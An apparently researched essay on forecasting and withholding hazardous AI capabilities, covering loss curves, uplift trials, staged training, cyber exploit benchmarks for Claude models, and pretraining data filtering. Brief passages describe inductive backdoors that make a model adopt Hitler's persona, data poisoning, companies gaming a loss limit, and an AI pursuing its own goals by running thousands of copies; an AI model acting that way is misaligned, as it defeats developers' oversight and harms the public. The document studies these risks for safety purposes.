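Loss is an average over the whole sample, so gaining a dangerous ability may barely change it. If one token in a million concerns enhancing viruses, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 2, the overall loss falls by 0.000002, which no one would notice.

Long tasks cause a different problem, because steady progress on each step can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. If a protocol has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the protocol about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A developer who tracks only completed protocols sees almost no progress until shortly before the jump.

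In a 2024 paper on the predictability of benchmark scores, David Owen extrapolated performance on a set of difficult language tasks across a tenfold increase in computation. His forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score and 18 for individual tasks. The larger error is more relevant here because a hazardous capability is more like an individual task than an average over many.

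People who rely on forecasts of new capabilities acknowledge how uncertain those forecasts are. Karnofsky, whose tripwires require a guess about which abilities will emerge soon, calls predicting them "a fraught exercise". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss is the best common measure of progress. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

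Post-training further weakens the link between loss and ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss helps to forecast how strong a model is after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so someone who watched only loss would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in that time.

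Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. A developer needs the upper limit to forecast how hazardous the model could become.

#### Indices built from many benchmarks

The index in these comparisons measures finished models, so it does include post-training. It is called the Epoch Capabilities Index, after the research organisation Epoch AI, and it uses the method of Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, all estimated together from a large table of scores. The expected score is

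score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models don't all have to be evaluated on the same benchmarks, which helps because old benchmarks become too easy and people keep releasing new ones.

To forecast with the index, a developer extends the trend in C and calculates the benchmark score that the extended trend implies. On an invented virology benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with a C of 130 scores 27%. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Next year's model would reach 138 and score 45% at the slower pace, or reach 145 and score 62% at the faster one. Choosing the wrong trend would therefore put the forecast off by 17 percentage points, about as much as Owen's typical error for a single task.

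Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examines show strong evidence of a speed-up, which it attributes to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). This kind of test is a sensible way to choose a curve, but it can detect a change of pace only after the change has begun. The index also measures general ability, so a model trained on an unusual amount of biology could score much higher on the relevant biology benchmark than the index would suggest.

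*Observational scaling laws* are similar, but they predict particular abilities. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced them in 2024, using about 100 existing models. They reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying factors, then related those factors to computation within each family of models. They also fitted an S-shaped curve from the factors to a harder ability, such as working as an agent. A curve fitted to the weaker models predicted how the stronger ones would perform. The method is inexpensive because it requires no new training runs. However, it needs some weaker models that occasionally succeed at the task, and there may be none for a truly new hazard.

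#### Small models and early checkpoints

A developer can also test the planned training recipe on a small scale. It trains models of, for example, a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the planned size on the same data mixture, gives each a short round of post-training, and tests them on the hazardous domain. On a four-choice test, the smallest models will probably all score about 25%, the same as guessing. The probability each model assigns to the right answer can rise well before the score does, so it is useful to record that too. Unlike a trend line, small models can also show how much difference the virology papers make, because the developer can train with and without them.

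Once the full run has started, the developer can test *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes early signs in training that the model would have very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. Checkpoints gave a useful general warning, but the company learned how good the model was at hacking from later testing, and then limited access to a small number of partners.

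### The harm people would do

To estimate the harm a model could cause, a developer needs to know how much it would help someone trying to cause harm, not just how well it scores on a virology test. In an *uplift trial*, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes it, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack with or without access to a model, and researchers compare their success rates.

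The non-profit Active Site ran a large trial of this kind in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, all the materials and very little instruction. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and use DNA to produce adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half of the participants had only the internet. The rest also had several of the language models available that summer, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with language models.

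In groups of about 76 people, that is roughly five successes against four. A trial this small could easily miss a doubling of the success rate, so it doesn't show that the models were useless, but it does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using 2025 models. It provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, and none about acquiring or releasing a dangerous virus.

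An uplift trial needs a finished model, so before training, a developer has only the trial of its previous model and experts' judgement of what a better one would change. The most detailed attempt to collect such judgements is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

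The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The expert estimate was that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

The institute also asked about two safeguards in the influenza scenario: protections against jailbreaks on models whose weights stay private, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

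Even if each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the rise from 0.3% to 1.25% would mean 950 additional expected deaths a year. On these figures, if the safeguards work, they would reduce that to 100, so keeping the capability out of every model would save at most 100 more lives a year, before subtracting any benefits of the capability. Larger epidemics would raise all of these numbers. The case for leaving the capability out is much stronger if a developer intends to publish the weights, or if governments don't require DNA screening, which no AI company can bring in by itself.

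These estimates cover the whole world and all AI models together, so a single developer can't use them directly as the effect of its own model. They also don't show how widely forecasters disagree. Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question, counting outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

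Respondents did agree that risk rises less than proportionally with success in the laboratory. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only about doubled despite the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because an attacker has many other ways to fail.

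### How earlier forecasts turned out

The outcomes of several forecasts from this chain are now known. The first three rows below are survey predictions. The others simply extend a trend line, to show how accurate someone who trusted it would have been.

| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the top virology team on the Virology Capabilities Test | After 2030, according to most participants | April 2025 or earlier |
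| Novices with only the internet complete the three laboratory tasks | 12% (superforecasters: 8%) | 6.6% |
| Novices with language models complete them | 27% (superforecasters: 16%) | 5.2% |
| Fall in OpenAI's loss in the nine months from February 2026 | 0.017 | About 0.117 |
| Rise in Epoch AI's index in the two years from April 2024 | 16 points | About 30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7's place on Anthropic's trend in the same kind of index | On the line | About 1 point above, within the error bars |

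The accurate forecasts were the one in the last row and the superforecasters' forecast for novices without AI. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's earlier trend, so even that trend has a mixed record as a predictor.

Forecasters and trend extrapolations both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The virology milestone arrived at least five years before most participants expected, when OpenAI's o3 matched a group of leading virologists within months of the survey. But forecasters greatly overestimated how much practical help novices would get from the models. At the median forecast of 27%, about 21 people in the group with language models would have finished the tasks, but only four did.

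Experts had said that reaching the virology milestone would be accompanied by a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic. Models reached it, but that same summer novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it. One possible explanation is that the test is a poor guide to danger. Another is that advice on fixing experiments mostly helps people who can already carry them out, which a trial with novices would not detect. The second possibility is more worrying, and a trial with trained biologists would be a good way to check it.

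The forecasters changed their minds only a little. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. People have badly underestimated AI progress, so these numbers shouldn't reassure a developer much.

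Choosing different forecasters may help a little. The virologists were the least accurate group, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the results still give some reason to include good generalist forecasters on any panel that advises on a training decision.

### Deciding with a poor forecast

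A developer that can't forecast a hazardous ability far ahead can use staged training, which requires only short forecasts. The developer divides the training run into stages, with a stopping point at the end of each. At each stopping point, it tests the ability, forecasts its level for the next stage, and continues only if the forecast is below a limit chosen in advance. The tests should follow a brief round of post-training, because a model straight out of pretraining can seem much weaker than it will be when finished. Staging suits abilities that grow gradually. Testing takes time and may leave computers idle, but this wastes far less than discovering the problem at the end of the run.

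Pachocki proposes something similar for the whole industry. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. For the reasons above, loss is a bad trigger for a particular hazard. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower.

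Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinitely bad loss but could still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted. They still support the proposal, because a flawed limit would gain time and others could improve it. For a decision about one capability, tests of that capability are a better trigger, with loss as a supplementary warning.

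The trigger should be below the level the developer considers dangerous, by a margin that depends on how wrong its forecasts tend to be. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on a four-choice virology test, and will accept a 5% chance of exceeding that score. Owen's forecasts for single tasks were off by an average of 18 points over a tenfold increase in computation. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 22.6 points, and the margin has to be 1.645 × 22.6, or about 37 points. The developer must then stop whenever its forecast is above 23%.

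That is absurd, because random guessing scores 25%. With a forecast this poor, a developer that requires 95% confidence can never train anything.

Shorter stages make this approach workable. If each stage only doubles the computation, and the developer's past forecasts have been off by an average of 5 points over a doubling, the standard deviation is about 6 points and the margin about 10. The developer can then continue as long as the forecast for the next stage is 50% or lower. If skilled users have also gotten 5 points more out of finished models than the company's testers did, that limit drops to 45%. A developer without records of these differences has no basis for a narrow margin and should start with a wide one.

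A developer can also decide by domain, without forecasting how capable the model would be. For example, it can ask whether the model should know about methods for enhancing pandemic viruses at all. This makes most sense when the answer is the same across the whole plausible range of ability. If leaving the domain out would slow research enough to cause 2 deaths a year, and estimates of the deaths from including it range from 5 to 1,000 a year, then leaving it out saves lives whichever estimate is right. If leaving it out would cause 60 deaths a year, the decision depends on which estimate is right.

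Deciding by domain takes much less work than building a chain of three uncertain estimates, and a developer can do it before spending anything on the training run. But it will sometimes remove knowledge from a model that would never have been dangerous. How much this matters depends on how much useful ability the model loses along with the domain.

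## Judging whether the capability can be separated from useful ones

A developer can get a rough idea of that loss, before it chooses a method, by asking three questions about the capability:

1. Does it rest on specific facts or on a general skill? Facts are much easier to filter out.
2. Could the model infer the missing facts from what remains? If so, the developer gives up the text and the model ends up with the capability anyway.
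3. Could the model look the facts up when someone uses it? If so, the developer has made the capability slower to use but hasn't removed it.

Withholding text works best for a capability that depends on facts the model can neither infer nor look up. A detailed protocol that appears in only a few restricted documents nearly fits this description. Hacking is a poor candidate on all three questions. Developers have also disclosed more about what happens in a leading model for hacking than for any other capability.

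### Hacking as a general skill

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, called a *vulnerability*, and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as taking over the computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its April 2026 model on both. The testers gave the model a program's source code in a container with no internet connection and essentially asked it to find a security flaw. In the operating system OpenBSD, the model found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

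Nobody had found these flaws, so no training document described them, and the model had no way to look them up. It worked them out from the code, and a filter that removed published accounts of security flaws would have left that code in place.

Mythos Preview could also exploit what it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities in widely used software. With two hours for each, it exploited 157 in the intended way, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited 15. On another benchmark, it attacked Chrome's JavaScript engine using a technique that a human specialist had privately considered and dismissed as too complex. The specialist knew of no public information about the technique.

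Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these hacking capabilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence" of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. The statement leaves open how much of the model's hacking ability came from security text in its pretraining data, or from programming exercises that happen to involve security. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without that material.

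Outsiders agree that the jump was real. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, though it adds that performance was already rising fast.

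There is some evidence that defensive and offensive skill can be separated. Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost useless at exploiting them. Starting from flaws it had found in Firefox, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. But this gap existed because exploitation is harder, and it closed as soon as a more capable model arrived. A developer could have kept the two skills apart by stopping at the level of Opus 4.6, but that would have meant giving up every other improvement as well.

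A developer can check for this pattern by taking several of its own models that learned from similar data but differ in general ability, and comparing their scores on the hazardous task with their scores on ordinary tasks in the same field. The capability is mostly a skill if the hazardous score rises along with ordinary programming scores, and mostly knowledge if it barely changes until the developer adds particular documents to the training data.

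### The attempt to hold back Claude Opus 4.7

A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the general public. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other capabilities. The announcement does not describe the method or the result.

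The model's test scores are public. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, relays them from the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: puzzles from hacking competitions | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws from a description | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: complete working exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

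Mythos Preview is generally more capable than Opus 4.7, so it would have scored higher even if Anthropic had done nothing to Opus 4.7. The large gap between their scores is therefore no evidence that the attempt worked.

Opus 4.6 is a better comparison. Opus 4.7 is clearly better at programming. For example, it scored 70% to Opus 4.6's 58% on a coding benchmark run by the company behind the programming tool Cursor. If hacking normally improves along with programming, a flat score on CyberGym is what we would expect from a successful intervention.

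But the flat score is weak evidence. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a change of one percentage point is about 15 tasks, which could easily be chance. Adjusting the testing setup can also change the score by several times the difference between the two models. Anthropic first reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised this to 73.8% after adjusting its setup to draw out more of the model's ability.

The Firefox results suggest the opposite. In 250 trials, Opus 4.7 produced three complete exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, which is no real difference. But Opus 4.7 got partway in 45.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic was trying to suppress exploit writing, the rate of partial success nearly doubled anyway, though the scores can't rule out that it would have risen even more without the intervention.

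To settle the question, Anthropic would need to compare two copies of the same model. It could take a checkpoint from partway through training, continue one copy with the intervention and one without it, and test both on hacking and ordinary programming. Suppose the copy without the intervention scored 80% on hacking and 70% on programming, and the copy with it scored 73% and 69%. The intervention would then have lowered the hacking score by seven percentage points and the programming score by one. A developer that wants credit for withholding a skill should publish this comparison, because nobody outside the company can reconstruct it from the final scores.

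Cyber skill increased further in later models, a setback for anyone hoping to limit the skill. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when run without safeguards. Claude Opus 5 followed in July.

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The system card compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

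| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: complete working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

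Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. *Claude Opus 5*, another commentary by thezvi, attributes this weakness partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. If that is right, a developer can partly hold back the offensive skill by not training it. But a model without that training still went from 22 working Firefox exploits to 131 in two months. And in AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, completing one of the simulations in eight out of ten attempts. Avoiding targeted training seems to delay the offensive capability only briefly.

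### One model with two sets of safeguards

For its most capable models, Anthropic has kept the capability and limited who can use it. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to complete the most dangerous ones.

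Anthropic kept this arrangement in version 5.1 and again in November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

The two sets of safeguards let Anthropic draw distinctions that it could not realistically draw in training data. For Opus 5, Anthropic permits users to search for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies ship software to customers. People who own a program usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The two searches require nearly the same skill but are likely to be requested by different people, and a classifier that reads the request can act on that difference.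 Anthropic made the same exception for Fable 5.1.

The weakness of this arrangement is that anyone who stole Fable 5.2 would also have Mythos 5.2. The arrangement also doesn't prove that separation is impossible. Anthropic sells the skill to defenders, so it has a reason to keep the skill even if it could remove it cleanly.

Anthropic has since extended strong safeguards to its cheaper models. It describes Opus 5.5 as the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. This is expected if hacking ability comes with general ability, because each generation of ordinary models would then need the protections that only the best model needed before.

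### Inferring what the developer left out

Knowledge seems easier to withhold from a model than skill, but filtering the training data can still fail. The filter can miss some of the material, or it can remove all of it and still leave enough clues for the model to infer what was removed.

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 is an early example of the first problem. Alec Radford and colleagues removed non-English web pages from its 40 gigabytes of training text, but later found about 10 megabytes of French (one part in 4,000) still in it, mostly phrases and quotations inside English pages. GPT-2 could nevertheless translate French into English, scoring 11.5 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. This beat several earlier systems that had learned without paired translations, though the best such system scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only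 5.

A filter that removes 99.9% of a subject may therefore leave a weak version of the capability behind. How weak depends on how much the remaining data helps. French shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with English, so a small amount of French text had a large effect. Virology likewise overlaps heavily with the cell biology that a developer would want to keep.

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements giving the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the models could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in, without first reasoning in writing. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, and models trained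 only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. GPT-3.5 was less reliable than GPT-4, and both struggled with complicated structures.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer, that all fit Adolf Hitler but none of which identified him on its own. The model put them together and adopted his persona. A filter that judges each document separately would have passed all 90.

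These experiments are less worrying for data filtering than they first appear. The models had already learned about Paris and Hitler in pretraining, so they only had to connect the clues to something familiar. If a technique had been filtered out of a model's training data, the model would have nothing familiar to connect the clues to. The researchers also trained the models on little besides the clues, whereas an ordinary corpus might contain a few relevant hints scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

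Inference is also much harder when the model has to combine facts without writing anything down. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and which city that spouse was born in. The models did no better than chance at naming the city where the person's spouse was born when they had to answer at once, but they usually succeeded when they could reason step by step in text. Today's leading models reason at length by default, so a developer should let its filtered model do the same when testing what it can infer.

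Some facts are much easier to infer than others. A capable chemist can often use general principles to work out a missing step in a standard synthesis. But nobody can use them to deduce which of thousands of possible mutations will change how a particular virus spreads, because that depends on details researchers learn by measuring. Filtering training data is more promising for facts that have to be measured. It is least promising for hacking, since everything needed to find a flaw is usually in the program itself.

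A developer can measure how well models infer what a filter removed by training models of several sizes on the filtered data and testing them on the removed material. If scores stay near chance as the models grow, there is little sign that they are inferring it. If larger models do steadily better, either they are inferring the answers or the filter missed some of the material, and the developer can search the training data to find out which.

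### Looking it up at the time of use

A model that can neither remember nor infer a fact may still be able to look it up. Search tools are now standard in AI products, and models have become very good at using them. In April 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. People who tried them gave up on about 70% after two hours. GPT-4o with a browsing tool correctly answered 1.9%, and OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built to search and read for many minutes at a time, correctly answered about half. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 83.7%.

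Agents can also use what they find to produce new ideas. In May 2025, the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a system of several agents that read the scientific literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. People did the laboratory work. Robin identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and early laboratory results supported the idea. Robin did this largely by combining findings from many papers, and someone might assemble a dangerous procedure that no single paper contains in the same way.

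A model can learn from its prompt what was left out of its training data, which weakens any policy of keeping it ignorant. The policy becomes weaker still as models get better at learning from what they read. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models nearly caught up with unfiltered ones when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, and those were small models reading one abstract. A frontier model can read hundreds of papers, notice where they disagree and ask follow-up questions.

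A developer that hosts the model can control its search tool. It can refuse certain queries, keep certain sites out of the results, and watch for users who seem to be assembling a weapon piece by piece. Developers already block sites for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, blocks some sites during certain tests so that its models can't find the answers online, and it publishes lists of those sites. A similar list could cover hazardous papers, though copies of a paper often appear on many sites.

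The developer of an open-weight model controls none of this. A user can connect any search tool, or download a folder of papers and give it to the model. Filtering then mainly protects against people who don't know what to look for, and against the model producing dangerous information that the user wouldn't have thought to search for.

Some information can't be looked up, because laboratories keep some results unpublished and a great deal of practical technique is never written down. Restrictions on new pathogen data would also help, because they would keep the data out of search results as well as training data. Someone who finds a procedure may still be unable to follow it. In the laboratory trial with novices, everyone had internet access, but hardly anyone finished the tasks.

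Evaluators can test how much filtering reduces the capability by comparing an unfiltered model with the filtered model, run both with and without a good search tool. If the unfiltered model scores 70% on the hazardous questions, the filtered one 30%, and the filtered one with search 65%, filtering lowers the score by 40 points without search but by only five for a user with internet access.

### The claim that dangerous abilities can't be carved out

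In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case against withholding capabilities. They argue that dangerous abilities can't be removed from a general intelligence because they aren't separate parts of it. To solve hard problems, a mind has to notice obstacles, search for ways around them and work out what it doesn't know. A mind that can do this in medicine or engineering can also do it in hacking. Natural selection, for example, never trained our ancestors to build rockets, but the general abilities it gave them were enough for humans to reach the Moon.

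Recent progress in AI hacking fits this argument well. Anthropic says it didn't aim for hacking skill in Mythos Preview or Opus 5, but both models have it. The argument is weaker where an ability depends on facts that must come from the outside world. Even a brilliant reasoner who has never seen the relevant measurements must find them or make them, and both take time, money and access to a laboratory. Current models are also much worse at drawing inferences than the argument assumes a superintelligence would be.

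A developer can still do some good by making a task slower and more expensive, even if the task remains possible. By ExploitGym's figures, someone using Opus 4.6 would work through about 60 vulnerabilities for each successful exploit, compared with about six for someone using Mythos Preview. A tenfold difference in effort stops some attackers, slows others and gives everyone more chances to notice them.

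Delay is especially valuable when defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings, software maintainers had patched less than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as good as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. Even six months would cover the full 135 days, though many organisations install updates late or never. Defenders have fewer chances to use a delay in biology, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than patching a program, and people can't prepare one for every possible virus.

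This reply works much better against human attackers than against the danger Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, an AI system pursuing its own goals. A tenfold increase in cost may stop a small group with a few thousand dollars, but it would be a much smaller obstacle to a system that can run thousands of copies of itself on its developer's computers.

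## Filtering the training data of language models

If a capability depends on facts, a developer can try to keep those facts out of the training corpus. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from three groups. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data of Anthropic models. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology, and Rathi and Radford removed text about medicine. All three groups followed much the same procedure, and a mistake at almost any step can spoil the result.

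### From a definition to a filtered model

The developer starts by defining the forget domain precisely enough for others to apply the definition. Rathi and Radford counted virology, human physiology and medical genetics as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. Other researchers could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. The choice would matter more for a real hazard, because it would determine which vaccine research the model can help with. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by using the WMDP biology questions to define what their models should not know.

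Next, the developer collects examples of hazardous and harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 papers that the WMDP team had collected for being close to hazardous, and 66,360 papers on general biology. A classifier trained only on scientific papers may miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story, so they had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. Their corpus was in English, which made filtering easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several difficulties of filtering, including the internet's many languages and the fact that the same text can be harmful in one context and harmless in another.

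The developer then trains a classifier on these examples, uses it to score every document in the corpus, and removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold. *Recall* is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removes. *Precision* is the share of the removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

A filter's precision can fall sharply when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has 1 million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. At a low threshold, the filter removes 95% of the hazardous documents and 1% of the harmless ones. At a high threshold, it removes 70% of the hazardous documents and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

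| Threshold | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 500 | 58% |

At the low threshold, more than nine in ten of the removed documents are harmless. The developer might not discover this by testing the classifier. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter would remove 950 hazardous documents and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This filter has an F1 of 0.97 on the test set and 0.16 on the corpus.

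Losing 9,990 documents out of a million removes only about 1% of the corpus, but it can remove much more of one subject because the filter doesn't pick documents at random. If the corpus has 20,000 biology documents and all the false alarms come from those, the developer loses about half of them.

The choice of threshold also affects how many hazardous documents the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues point out that a model learns as much from a document the filter missed as it would have with no filter. They also cite research on data poisoning, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model is roughly constant, whatever the model's size. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, bigger models need better filters. In a corpus of 10 million documents, the low threshold would miss 500 hazardous ones, and the filter's miss rate would have to fall to a tenth of its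 current level to bring that back to 50.

After removing documents, the developer has to replace them. Otherwise the filtered model trains on less text than the unfiltered one, and nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from the missing content or the smaller amount of text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues partly refilled the gap with documents that contained suspicious words but had been approved by the classifier, which kept the amount of science in the corpus about the same.

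The developer then trains the model from scratch on the filtered corpus. Filtering is more effective when it starts at the first token. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They suggest that a developer that also wants a full version for approved users could train the filtered model first and add the dual-use material afterwards, without a second complete training run.

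Finally, the developer tests the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model on both the knowledge the filter should remove and the knowledge it should preserve. The tests of preserved knowledge should concentrate on the subjects closest to what was removed. A filter for weapons knowledge reduces performance in ordinary chemistry and biology first, and averaging those scores with scores in law, history and programming would hide the loss.

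### Anthropic's experiment and its "33%"

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation searched each document for hazardous names from a list and measured how densely they occurred. Another method, which also needed very little computation, checked which pairs of neighbouring words each document contained.

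Two methods used a "canary", a model exposed to hazardous text through either extra training or examples in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the hazardous text. In the last two methods, a language model judged each document against written rules. One used a small model trained on labelled examples, and the other put the rules in the prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.

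No labelled documents existed for testing these classifiers, so Chen and colleagues made some. They asked a version of Claude without the usual refusals to answer hazardous questions from WMDP, and asked the ordinary version to answer harmless science questions. On these synthetic documents, the prompted Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small trained model came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model to scan it.

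They then tried to improve the small model's filter. Adding the name search made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on all the data.

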